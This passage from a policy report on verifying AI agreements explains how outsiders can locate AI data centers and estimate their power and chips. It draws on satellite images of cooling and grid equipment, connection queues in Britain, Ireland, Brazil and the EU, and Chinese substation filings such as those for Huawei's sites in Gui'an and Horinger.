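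The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious and considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, partly because the buildings can look too generic. It regards automatic detection as mostly hypothetical for now, because the software would need many training images and would have to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Clymer's result does not settle whether such searches would work, because recognizing a data center in a picture is much easier than finding all of them in a country.

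### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Since the computers' electricity ends up as heat, cooling equipment can serve as a rough electricity meter. Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of products. For each type of equipment, the model predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features visible in a sharp image, such as the number and width of its fans and the floor space it covers. The researchers then calculate:

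IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak overhead of the site

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as lights and power supplies. By default, the total is 1.2 times the IT power for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for others.

The model's estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling capacity for Google's building in Omaha is based on seven cooling towers with two 5.5 m fans each, or about 15 MW per fan. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total power. Using Google's ratio of 1.2 between total and IT power, the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW.

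The model's predictions fall between 77% and 118% of the reference values that Epoch AI collected for other sites. This range overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers adjusted the model using the same values, and the largest error was higher before they did. In two cases where they knew the true cooling capacity, the estimates were almost exact. Based on product specifications, however, the real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, and an ordinary image can't show details such as fan speed.

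Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious outdoor fans but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat.

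Cooling equipment is often a better guide than a substation to how much power a site uses now, because a substation may be sized for halls that don't exist yet. At Colossus, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and the published expected capacity was 300 MW.

### A photograph of a Soviet control room

Intelligence analysts estimated electricity use at secret sites long before data centers existed. In 1958 the CIA wanted to know how much power three Soviet nuclear sites in the Urals used, because the output of plutonium and enriched uranium depends directly on electricity. Soviet censors treated the region's power system as secret.

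That August, Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, noticed a picture in the popular Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the control room of the Urals grid in Sverdlovsk. A diagram of the network covered one wall, but censors had taped over the names and meters, and the picture cut off the diagram's edges. *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt's now-declassified article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how Reeves, his colleague in the Nuclear Energy Division, worked out what the diagram showed.

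Reeves recognized the Kama hydroelectric station first, because a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of the lines leaving it. Soviet publications also described two new 220 kV lines from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could identify that substation too. Eight generator symbols elsewhere on the wall matched the eight machines that British visitors had seen at a power plant near Chelyabinsk in 1957.

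He needed three more months to understand the details and another two to work out the implications. By his rough count, he used more than 140 other sources, including 103 articles from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Cameras on high-altitude balloons had also photographed some of the routes. The width of one clearing through the forest suggested it held two 110 kV lines.

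A Soviet anniversary book gave the length of a 220 kV line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad and found that it ended at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the uranium enrichment plant north of Sverdlovsk. He concluded that three 220 kV lines and seven 110 kV lines supplied the plant.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated its supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, and that of the plutonium site at Kyshtym at 150 MW, plus or minus 30%. He had concluded that the dots on the substation symbols stood for switches, not transformers, so he couldn't use them to estimate the power passing through each substation. Instead he calculated the supply from the layout of the lines and the output of the power plants. Later photographs confirmed that the dots stood for switches.

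Adding up the capacity of the lines would have given a higher figure. The ten lines together could have carried about 1.6 GVA, assuming 500 A for each 110 kV line and 800 A for each 220 kV line.

In July 1959 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk. The photographs confirmed most of what Reeves had inferred about its substations, and analysts concluded that his estimate was about 10% too high. Their conclusion was also an estimate from outside, because they had no access to the plant's meters.

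Reeves's work is a good precedent for measuring a site that analysts already suspect, but a weaker one for discovering a site, because the CIA already knew of all three places and was fairly sure what two of them made. Today's analysts have much better pictures, but estimating a site's output from its power is harder for them, because the computing a data center gets from each megawatt varies with its chips.

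### What images cannot show

An image of cooling equipment or a substation doesn't directly show which chips are inside. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Hohhot has 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates that Meta's site at Eagle Mountain has 133 MW and 151,000 H100-equivalents, almost twice the computing capacity with about a fifth less power. The difference comes from the chips Epoch AI believes each company is using. An analyst who assumed that both sites ran H100s, at 1.5 kW of IT power each, would have wrongly ranked Hohhot first in computing capacity.

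Images taken during construction may help a little. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that, before the roof goes on, the foundations could show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. An analyst would still have to guess what is in the racks.

A building's appearance can help identify its owner, as in Madison County, where the researchers knew what Amazon's data centers looked like. A standard design used by an independent developer would reveal much less.

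According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and aerial images with inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors inside a site could check the chips directly and ask for records of their use.

Sites that use spare capacity on an existing connection are the hardest to detect by looking at grid equipment. A factory, bitcoin mine or older data center may already have enough lines and transformers, so its substation could look the same before and after a switch to AI. A mine cooled by simple fans would normally need new chillers or cooling towers for the latest AI racks, and a sharp image could show them. An older data center with good cooling might need only new servers, which staff can carry in through the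 loading dock.

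## Which countries publish connection requests

Satellite images show a data center only once construction has begun. Earlier warning depends on published requests for power, and countries with open power markets differ widely in what they publish. Great Britain publishes detailed totals but withholds the names. Brazil handles large requests individually and makes them public. Ireland's rules focus instead on publishing how much capacity the grid has left.

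### Great Britain's totals

The energy regulator Ofgem and the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which plans and runs the grid, both study the British queue. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation on data centers in the queue, reports that contracted requests rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Peak demand in Great Britain in 2025 was 45 GW. Data centers accounted for about 73 GW of the queue:

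| Project size | Projects | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 MW | 11 | 76 MW |
| 10 to 50 MW | 47 | 1,370 MW |
| 50 to 100 MW | 51 | 3,492 MW |
| 100 to 500 MW | 166 | 36,632 MW |
| Over 500 MW | 40 | 31,408 MW |

Projects over 100 MW make up 93% of the requested megawatts. Ofgem estimates that building all 315 projects would cost £693 billion, about 23% of the UK's economic output in 2025, so most of them will probably not be built soon.

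Ofgem knows much more than it publishes. NESO surveyed developers in November 2025, and in March 2026 it ordered everyone with a demand project in the transmission queue to supply project data. Local network companies ran a similar voluntary survey. Ofgem has also compared the answers with the public company register, which could help reveal who is behind a shell company. A British inspector would therefore start with project-level data rather than the public table above.

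NESO has refused requests for more detail. In November 2025 someone asked for the number, size, rough location, type and status of new demand connections. NESO (2025) refused, saying that it kept no single register and that collecting the data from contracts and other files would be too burdensome. Three months later another person asked for the names and capacities of consumers connected to the transmission network. NESO (2026) also refused, saying that the industry's connection code requires it to publish a register of generators but not of consumers. It also cited the Utilities Act 2000, which makes it a crime, with some exceptions, to disclose information obtained under the act. NESO says it is considering a register of demand connections.

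A separate NESO list, the Existing Agreement Register, includes some consumers, but only those that consented, so it has the same weakness as ERCOT's voluntary list in Texas.

Even the official totals are hard to reconcile. National Grid (2026), which owns the transmission network in England and Wales, counted about 70 GW of directly connected demand in the revised queue. A month later, NESO's refusal letter gave a total of about 20 GW for all of Great Britain. In the same month, NESO's *Demand Call for Input* (2026), a summary of its survey, reported 93 GW. Excluding 21 GW of batteries, the survey total is 72 GW, close to National Grid's figure. The 20 GW figure is probably too low, because NESO had not finished sorting projects into categories and warned that the figure could change substantially.

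The survey summary attributes 50.8 GW to data centers and divides the responses by transmission zone, but it does not name any projects. NESO could not match about 16 GW of the responses to a project in its connection records. Only 32% of the data-center projects had secured a customer for their computing, so even the complete file would not show an inspector who would use most of the sites.

Developers can also change a project's type. Ofgem found that between May 2024 and August 2025 they switched at least 9 GW of requests in the transmission queue from batteries to data centers. Outsiders may be able to trace some of these switches, because batteries also supply power and so normally appear by name in the public register of generators. A researcher could look there for battery projects that disappeared or shrank during those months, then check whether a data center had replaced them.

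### An anonymous list of projects

In Britain, UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London and in the south-east and east of England, publishes individual requests. Its *Large Demand List* covers customers that have committed to a connection of 5,000 kilovolt-amperes or more, roughly 5 MW, which could run about 2,800 H100s. Each entry gives the application date, a rounded capacity and the grid supply point (the substation where the national network feeds the local one). The company replaces project names with arbitrary numbers and reviews the list monthly. Readers have to register to see it.

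The list doesn't identify data centers, but UK Power Networks' *Data Centres by Local Authority* can help, because it gives the capacity of working and planned data centers in each council district. If a 60 MW entry appeared on the list just as planned data-center capacity in a nearby district rose by 60 MW, the two would probably be the same project. A researcher could then search that council's planning applications for a building of suitable size.

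Someone who saved every edition could also use the application dates to estimate a completion rate, which ERCOT's charts do not allow. A project that disappeared from the list might have been connected or cancelled, so they would have to check it against the rise in working capacity. The estimated rate would also be too high, because customers who gave up before committing are never listed.

The low threshold also makes the list useful for finding split projects, although rounding could hide a cluster of requests just below a threshold.

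If a developer lost its tenant but kept its place in the queue, its entry on the list would not change. One project that lost its tenant is a planned £2 billion AI data center at Loughton in Essex, in UK Power Networks' area. Microsoft withdrew from it in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), the local network operator had reportedly warned the developer that enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s.

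### The British reforms of 2026

Ofgem wants to remove speculative requests from the queue. It has proposed that data centers above 40 MW post security of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW when they accept a connection offer. A 100 MW project would have to post about £24 million to £71 million. The developer would get the money back when the site is energized and lose it if the project ended early or broke the rules.

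Ofgem compared this design with one in which the security would grow over time. It gave its preferred version the top score for discouraging weak applications, but only three out of five for encouraging developers to withdraw projects that are no longer viable. Once a developer has posted the full amount, it has less reason to reconsider the project regularly. The British queue could therefore become much shorter and still contain projects that nobody expects to finish.

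Ofgem also proposed milestones at which developers would have to show they had a credible user, had ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times, and had enough money and technical skill. Its preferred threshold for these checks is 10 MW of computing equipment. Network companies would learn from this evidence which sites were serious and, for many, who would run the computers. Nothing in the consultation suggests that the public would see it. Ofgem planned to decide on both measures before the end of 2026.

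The UK government plans to publish a list of strategically important projects that would go to the front of the queue, including those in its AI Growth Zones, according to a government press release. The list could reveal large AI sites well before they open, but only those whose developers want official support.

HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published on October 28, sets conditions for that support. According to Legal 500, strategic data centers would have to report their energy and water use every year and share security information with the government. The government also says it may help strategic projects take over connection contracts that other developers hold for dates before 2030. An old request that an outsider had dismissed as a warehouse or a stalled business park could then become an AI data center with little further warning. Neither the Covenant nor the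 related consultation response explains how a transfer would work.

### Ireland

Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) published new rules for large energy users, mostly data centers, on December 12, 2025 (Matheson, *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*, 2026). The rules require grid operators to regularly publish how much capacity is available and where the network is or will be constrained. This helps developers choose a site, but it doesn't show who has applied for a connection.

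Published spare capacity could still be an indirect sign of new connection requests. If the figure for one substation fell from 200 MW to 50 MW between two editions, a new customer might have reserved 150 MW there. Engineers might also have changed their assumptions about the network, so the drop would only be a reason to check local planning files.

Ireland's conditions for connecting to the grid may produce better records. According to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), a data center above 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA), roughly 10 MW, must provide generation on or near the site that can run when needed. It must also arrange new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of its yearly demand. Power plants and wind farms normally need planning permission, so an application for a gas plant beside an empty industrial plot would be a strong hint that a data center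 is planned there.

The CRU's earlier proposal would have required large users to report their emissions and renewable energy use, which the grid operators would have passed on for publication, according to Mondaq's *CRU Proposed Decision Paper on Large Energy Users*. Such reports would cover sites already in operation, so they could help an inspector check a list of known data centers but would give no early warning.

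### Brazil

In Brazil, a large consumer that wants to connect directly to the national transmission network needs permission from the Ministry of Mines and Energy. *Conexão à Rede Básica do Sistema Interligado Nacional* (2025), slides from the ministry's planning secretariat, lists four steps: the ministry issues an order, the grid operator ONS gives an opinion on access, the consumer receives an authorization, and the consumer signs a contract to use the network. The ministry issued 18 such orders for data centers from 2020 to May 2025, 12 of them after the start of 2024. The orders appear in the official gazette and normally name the company and the location.

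The ministry also publishes connection requests on a public portal, according to an article by GESEL (2025), an electricity research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. In a separate 2025 presentation, GESEL made forecasts for 2030 to 2040 by choosing individual data-center projects from the portal. Researchers could not do this with the totals that Ofgem and ERCOT publish.

Brazil's records quickly showed the surge in data-center projects. In May 2024 the ministry had requests from 12 projects for up to 2.5 GW by 2037. By August it had requests from 22 projects for up to 9 GW by 2035, according to EPE (2024), the government's energy planning company. If the earlier requests had not changed, the ten additional projects would average about 650 MW each. EPE could also identify the five states where the projects were located.

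Brazil's energy minister said requests for access opinions had reached 38 GW by June 2026, according to Hein (2026) in *Brazil has accumulated 38 GW in requests for access permits*. The country's planners forecast that data centers will use an average of 304 MW in 2026 and 3,457 MW in 2030, according to Canal Solar. The 2030 figure is only about 9% of the requested capacity. The two are not strictly comparable, because the forecast is for average use and the requests are for maximum use, but most data centers run fairly steadily.

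Brazil is now approving more requests. BNamericas' *Race for energy* (2026) reports that ONS released 7 GW for data centers in April 2026. That is about twice the average data center load forecast for 2030, so Brazil's approvals probably include many projects that will be built late or not at all.

Smaller data centers that buy from a local distributor would not appear in the public record, because the ministry's procedure covers only the high-voltage network. The company named in the order may not be the eventual user. The law firm BMA describes a new national access policy, introduced in December 2025, that uses registration periods. Requests may therefore arrive in bunches that reflect the official calendar more than any change in demand.

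ONS opinions look five years ahead, but consumers can sign network contracts only three years ahead, so a data center that grows in stages must have its opinion revised before it can contract for the later ones. According to a partly redacted letter from ONS (2026), some developers argue that a revision should not count as a new request, which would put it behind others in the chronological queue. Their proposal would make a site's growth harder for an inspector to track, because counting each revision as a new request would give every stage its own dated entry.

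### The European Union's reporting duty

The European Union has the lowest size threshold of the systems described here. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation require operators to report each data center with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, enough for about 330 H100s. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. Operators first had to file by September 15, 2024, and now file every May. They report the site's floor area, installed power, electricity and water use, waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic to a European database.

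The European Commission publishes these figures as totals for each country and for the whole EU, and keeps the data on individual sites confidential. Many operators missed the first deadline, so the totals are incomplete. The database is also limited as an early warning system because operators report on sites that are already running, and none of the figures show whether a site's chips are for AI.

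An inspector with access to the EU database could still use it to find an undeclared data center, by comparing it with a list of electricity customers above 500 kW and asking why some sites were missing. UK operators do not have to report to it because the UK has left the EU, but Irish operators do.

### The records compared

| Record | Entries | Name | Location | Megawatts | Stage | Published | Starts at |
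|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofgem's queue analysis | Totals | No | Great Britain | By size band | Contracted | In a 2026 consultation | 1 MW project |
| NESO's survey | Totals | No | Transmission zone | By technology | Connection agreement held | After a survey | Transmission-level agreements |
| UK Power Networks' list | Projects | No | Grid supply point | Rounded | Committed | Reviewed monthly | 5,000 kVA |
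| Irish grid operators' capacity data | No requests | No | Parts of the grid | Spare capacity | None | Regularly | Not applicable |
| Brazilian ministry's portal and orders | Projects | Usually | State or municipality | Yes | Requested or approved | As cases proceed | Direct connection to the national network |
| EU database | Totals | No | Member state | Totals | Operating | Yearly | 500 kW of computing equipment |

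### What leads to publication

NESO publishes a register of generators because the connection code requires it to, but it has no equivalent for consumers because the code doesn't mention one. Confidentiality explains little of this difference, since a power plant's name and size are no less commercially sensitive than a data center's. The United States has a similar gap because FERC wrote its rules for fair and open access to the queue with power plants in mind.

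Information about large connections in Brazil becomes public because a ministry decides on each large consumer's connection, and ministries normally publish their decisions. Similarly, Meta's campus in Louisiana became public because a commission had to approve power plants for it. Where a network company can agree to a connection by private contract, as in Britain, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to release.

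Sharing costs among customers has a weaker effect on what gets published. Ofgem investigated the British queue because consumers may have to pay for lines that nobody uses, and it collected details on hundreds of projects. It published only totals because it was writing rules for the whole sector and didn't need to justify a decision on any one site.

A government that lets some developers jump the connection queue has to tell the others who they are. Britain's list of priority projects would cover the sites its government favors, which are the least likely to be undeclared.

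Whether a country publishes connection requests seems to have little to do with how much AI computing it has. The United States has the most but no national list of large-load requests, while Brazil has far less and publishes them individually. This pattern is tentative, because it rests on only a few countries and other explanations are possible.

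## China's state-owned grid and its planning records

China has no public queue of large electricity customers. The state-owned grid companies keep connection applications confidential, so outsiders have to rely on files that local governments post for other purposes. Some of these files are more detailed than anything Texas or Britain publishes about a single customer. One gives the coordinates, transformer sizes and layout of a substation that Huawei planned for a data center in Guizhou province.

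### Who connects large customers

State Grid, the world's largest utility, runs the transmission and local networks in most provinces. China Southern Power Grid covers five provinces and regions in the south, including Guizhou. Inner Mongolia Power, which belongs to the regional government, serves western Inner Mongolia, including Hohhot, the site of Huawei's Horinger campus. Each of the three companies owns the wires, sells electricity to most customers and directs the power plants in its area, though other state-owned groups own most of the plants. Each company therefore does the work that ERCOT and the local utilities divide in Texas.

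The National Development and Reform Commission sets China's economic plans. The National Energy Administration, which reports to it, writes the national power plans and supervises the grid companies. Provincial planning and energy authorities decide which new lines and substations go into the provincial plan.

In February 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a program to move computing from the crowded east to western regions with cooler weather and plenty of renewable power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) lists the program's eight regional hubs and ten data-center clusters, which include Horinger in Inner Mongolia and Gui'an in Guizhou. Outsiders looking for new data centers can search the districts of those ten clusters first.

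A search of those districts would still miss many sites. According to Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a 2023 directive called for the hubs to receive 60% of new computing and for "rigid implementation", which suggests that builders had not been following the plan. Several of the substations described below are in Datong, a city in Shanxi province outside all eight hubs.

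### A Huawei application in Guizhou

*贵安华为云数据中心高端园A4地块220kV变电站工程* (李, 蒋 and colleagues, 2024) assesses the environmental effects of a 220 kV substation for Huawei's cloud business in Gui'an. Its annexes document most of the steps in the application.

| Date | Step | Office |
|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2023 | Registration of the data center, with about 200,000 square meters of floor space | Gui'an economic development bureau |
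| December 8, 2023 | Approval of the substation | Gui'an administrative approval bureau |
| Not given | Review of the substation's design | Guizhou subsidiary of China Southern Power Grid |
| March 2024 | Environmental report, with comments from three outside experts | Provincial environment department |

The grid company's review would normally stay between the utility and its customer, but Huawei's file includes it as an annex. It names the two existing substations that would feed the site and puts the site under the provincial control room. It also required Huawei to finish the new substation by September 2024 or have the review checked again. The environmental report allowed nine months for construction, so a start in April 2024 would have missed that deadline by several months.

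Huawei planned to install three 100 MVA transformers at first and eight eventually. If it kept one in reserve, the substation could deliver about 190 MW with three and 665 MW with eight. Anyone who read the file would have known the planned size of the finished campus before Huawei built the first phase.

One outside expert told the engineers to add the site's coordinates, and another told them to fill in the missing project code. The file gives less detail on the data center's purpose, describing the buildings only as a data center with supporting facilities. It also omits the routes of the incoming lines.

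### What stays closed and what local governments post

The grid companies do not publish load applications, detailed network plans or control-room data, but parts of this information appear in other public records. Large projects need an energy-saving review, for which the developer estimates its yearly electricity use, and provincial authorities have posted some of the decisions. Grid companies advertise tenders for transformers and lines, often under the name of the substation. But a customer that owns its substation, as Huawei does in Gui'an, buys the transformers itself, so the grid company's tenders may not include them.

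Environmental files are the most useful of these records. 大同市生态环境局's *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复* (2025) is the Datong environmental bureau's approval of a substation for a computing center called Volcano Cloud Taihang. Volcano is the cloud brand of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, though the only company named in the approval is a local one. The substation has three 150 MVA transformers, one of them a spare, and two new lines, 10.4 and 35.3 km long, connect it to the grid. Even a long entry in a US queue would rarely include this much detail. The company's own report, 火山云 (2025), also includes the coordinates of each turn in the lines.

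A year later, 火山云 (2026) described an expansion of the same site. A half-kilometer line would serve it at first, and a 21.5 km line would later run to a 500 kV station that the grid company had not yet built, so the customer's file also showed part of the region's grid plan.

*贵安华为云数据中心AZ3马场区域一期项目220kV变电站工程环境影响评价报告表* (徐, 2025) covers a second Huawei Cloud substation in Gui'an. A report from the energy company Envision (远景, 2025) covers a substation in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, for what its title calls an AI computing park. Few American filings state a site's purpose in the title. The Guizhou files also include *中国建设银行贵州贵安新区数据中心及大数据应用示范基地项目（一期）*, on a 220 kV substation for a bank's data center, so a connection of that voltage does not by itself show that a data center is for AI.

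The files also carry a project code that can link one record to another, much as the site number did in Abilene. The code's first four digits seem to give the year and month of registration. The Guizhou code begins with 2310, which matches the registration in October 2023. Envision's code begins with 2501, so the company probably registered its project in January 2025, 11 months before the environmental report. The pattern is not completely reliable, because the code on Volcano's report of March 2025 begins with 2510, which would mean October 2025.

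Some evidence suggests that access has narrowed. Envision's report of December 2025 and Volcano's of March 2026 both give coordinates. In July 2026 the public version of 中云智谷's *中联绿色大数据产业基地三期220kV变电站项目* (2026), for another data center in Datong, left the coordinates blank and omitted the contact person. It still names the town and the industrial park, so a searcher could find the site with satellite images. The blank field could be the company's choice, and the Datong bureau had published Volcano's coordinates only four months earlier. The change is clearer for company records. In 2023 the Shanghai data firm Wind cut some foreign clients off from information about who owns Chinese companies, which makes it harder to trace the owner of a site with an unfamiliar name.

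### Substations inside buildings

Huawei's substation in Gui'an is a two-story building 136 meters long, 40 meters wide and 15 meters high. The transformers are on the ground floor and the 220 kV switchgear is upstairs. Underground cables bring in the power. Satellite images would show the same roof whether it covered three transformers or eight, so an analyst could not count them as they could in an American switchyard.

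An indoor substation in China is not a sign of concealment, because national technical rules require indoor substations in the quietest urban zones and permit them in other parts of cities. They also save land. The environmental report compares Huawei's design with an outdoor substation elsewhere in Guizhou, which takes up 23,040 square meters for 540 MVA of transformers. Huawei's would take up 5,528 square meters for 800 MVA.

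Volcano's substation in Datong is also fully indoors, but its lines run overhead on 128 towers, so an analyst could still estimate the supply from the wires. The approval describes a single 400 mm² conductor, which could plausibly carry 800 A. At that current, each line can deliver about 305 MVA, almost exactly the capacity of the two working transformers. This method also fails where the cables are underground, as in Gui'an. The analyst would then have to rely on the cooling equipment, or on the environmental file if the government had posted it.

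### Counting data centers

The broadest published survey of Chinese AI data centers comes from Strider, a company that sells intelligence from open sources, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US nonprofit. It covers facilities that Chinese sources describe as an "intelligence computing center" or "supercomputing center" and link to machine learning or similar uses. It includes only sites that are owned by a Chinese organization and were announced before March 2025.

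Strider and SCSP found 207 such sites, of which 106 were at least partly operating and 101 had only been announced. A higher figure often cited beside theirs, "more than 250", comes from an analyst at a consultancy tied to China's industry ministry, who counted centers that builders had started or finished by mid-2024.

The sites had over 750 exaflops of existing or planned computing capacity, where an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. That was more than twice the government's national target for 2025, mainly because Strider and SCSP counted each site at its full planned size. Some sites may take five to ten years to reach that size. Chinese announcements also rarely state the precision of the calculations, which can change the figure by a factor of two. If all the announced figures were for 16-bit numbers, the usual choice for AI, 750 exaflops would be roughly 750,000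 H100-equivalents, about 350,000 of them at operating sites.

The search terms probably missed some of the largest sites. None of the project names in the environmental files above contains either term; they use words such as "cloud data center", "computing power center" and "big data industry base" instead. Strider may have found some of these sites through press descriptions, but its database is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check. The survey is more useful as evidence that local governments announce many projects than as a list an inspector could rely on.

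### Counting chips

Another approach is to count chips instead of buildings. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Where the computing comes from | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
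| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The evidence is uneven. The first and third rows are based on sales figures and company reports. The other two come largely from simulations that draw on press reports of smuggling and, for the rented chips, tender documents. After news broke of a plan by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, the estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing that Chinese models would need, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are uncertain enough that it could be luck.

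More than a third of this computing is outside China, so Chinese grid records would not show it. About 1.8 million H100-equivalents are inside the country, five times as many as in the operating sites that Strider and SCSP found. The numbers differ partly because ChinaTalk's estimate is newer. The rest of the difference may be chips in company data centers that the survey did not cover, in smaller rooms, or in warehouses.

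### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Horinger is the best-documented large AI site in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reconstructs its growth from seven sharp satellite images and a few Chinese announcements.

| Date | Evidence | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Official ceremony and land clearing | 0 | 0 |
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 finished, with cooling fans turning | 19,000 | 42 MW |
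| May 12, 2026 | Fans turning at Building 4 and cars parked outside | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 18, 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 22, 2026 (forecast) | Local government notice of Building 2's completion filing | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 17, 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 under construction | 141,000 | 351 MW |

The ceremony gave outsiders 20 months' warning of the first building, the same as the grid slides gave at New Carlisle. The images helped distinguish the AI buildings from the rest. Huawei cleared three zones on the same day, but the buildings in the northern zone lack the cooling that AI racks need. A record of the whole campus's electricity demand would therefore have overstated the AI computing.

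In images from March 5, 2026, water vapor was rising from Building 1's cooling towers. Building 4 also had cooling towers, but they gave off no vapor and a crane still stood over the building, so Epoch AI waited two more months before counting it.

Based on company disclosures and estimates of which chips Huawei could supply, Epoch AI concluded that the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. It reduced its estimate because only about 76% of the racks in the Horinger district were reportedly in use. If Huawei's buildings were full, the estimate would be closer to 107,000 than 81,000.

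Epoch AI's forecast for Building 2 starts from a local government notice that the building completed an official filing around September 23, 2026, and adds three months for installing servers. For Building 6, Epoch AI averaged the roughly two years that earlier buildings took and the 550 days it estimated for a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus. One report mentions an unconfirmed second phase that could bring the campus to 50 buildings.

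None of the dated entries cites a grid record. Epoch AI's best evidence came from the cooling equipment, and the most useful Chinese documents were local announcements meant to advertise the project.

Horinger is also small by American standards. It has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. In August 2026 it had reached roughly the size of the world's largest site two years earlier, which Epoch AI puts at 80,000 H100-equivalents.

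### Why less efficient chips are easier to see

Dividing Horinger's 170 MW of IT power by its 81,000 H100-equivalents gives about 2.1 kW each, compared with 1.5 kW for an actual H100. Epoch AI notes that Huawei still depends on 5 to 7 nanometer-class manufacturing. This is an older generation than Nvidia's suppliers use, so Huawei's chips do less work for the same power. By ChinaTalk's figures, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.77 H100s and a 910B to about 0.34, so matching 81,000 H100s would take roughly 105,000 of the 910C or 240,000 of the 910B.

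More chips need more racks and buildings, and more cooling towers to remove the extra heat. The table shows how many sites a developer would need to keep each one below 10 MW, the size at which satellite searches become reliable. As in the earlier examples, it adds a fifth to the IT power for cooling and losses.

| Chips | IT power per H100-equivalent | Whole site, 100,000 H100-equivalents | Sites below 10 MW |
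|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 0.75 kW | 90 MW | 10 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.5 kW | 180 MW | 19 |
| Huawei's mix at Horinger | 2.1 kW | 252 MW | 26 |

A cluster of Huawei chips needs nearly three times the power of an equally capable GB200 cluster, so it also needs a larger substation and thicker power lines. As a side effect, export controls on Nvidia chips have made Chinese computing easier for outsiders to detect.

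The effect may grow, since Epoch AI assumes that Building 6 will use about 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips, which would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or over 3.5 kW per H100-equivalent. That unit counts only peak calculation speed, however. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, scores poorly on this measure but may serve finished models better than an H100 because its memory is fast. A building that uses more power per H100-equivalent may still be well suited to answering users' questions.

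A government that wanted a hidden cluster would probably reserve its best chips for it. China has several hundred thousand H100-equivalents of foreign chips, including smuggled ones from Nvidia's newer generations. If GB200s filled Horinger's 170 MW, the site would hold about 227,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. An inspector who assumed that every Chinese site ran Ascends could therefore underestimate a site's computing capacity almost threefold.

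### Could China hide a large site?

Most large Chinese sites can be found through local disclosures. Officials hold ceremonies and publish the number of chips a building will hold, because they are competing for investment and for credit under a national program. Developers also need several government offices to sign off, and a long power line adds more. Volcano's line in Datong crossed a protected ecological zone, so the city government had to issue a separate opinion that this was legal. A searcher who reads Chinese and checks provincial environment websites could probably find many large commercial sites that American databases do not yet cover.

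All of this evidence comes from projects that nobody was trying to hide. The engineers in Guizhou certified that their submission involved no state secrets, and the file includes a statement from Huawei Cloud agreeing to publication of the full text. China's environmental assessment law exempts projects from public consultation if the state requires them to be kept secret. The central government could keep the registration, energy review, environmental report and tender off the internet with a single instruction, and the grid company would already be treating the application as confidential.

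A missing environmental file could help reveal a hidden data center. Suppose satellite images show all 101 data centers in a province, of which 100 are ordinary and one is hidden and has no file. If the province posts files for 95% of the ordinary ones, only six sites would have no file, and an inspector could look closely at each. If it posts files for half of them, 51 sites would have no file, and the list would be much less useful. Nobody has published the share of data centers with posted files for any Chinese province, although it would be fairly easy to estimate by checking whether known data centers have files online.

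Even a high share would not help find a site that doesn't show up in images, such as a military base or an old smelter that already had a large connection. Cooling equipment would still be hard to disguise at 250 MW, so the search would rely mainly on images and chip records. A Chinese planning record is good evidence that a site exists, but the absence of a record is almost no evidence that there is no site.

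The concentration of China's grid records would make inspection easier if China agreed to open them, for example under a treaty. Three companies hold the connection records for nearly the whole country, whereas an inspector in the United States would have to ask hundreds of utilities.

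## The Gulf states and other systems run by a single utility

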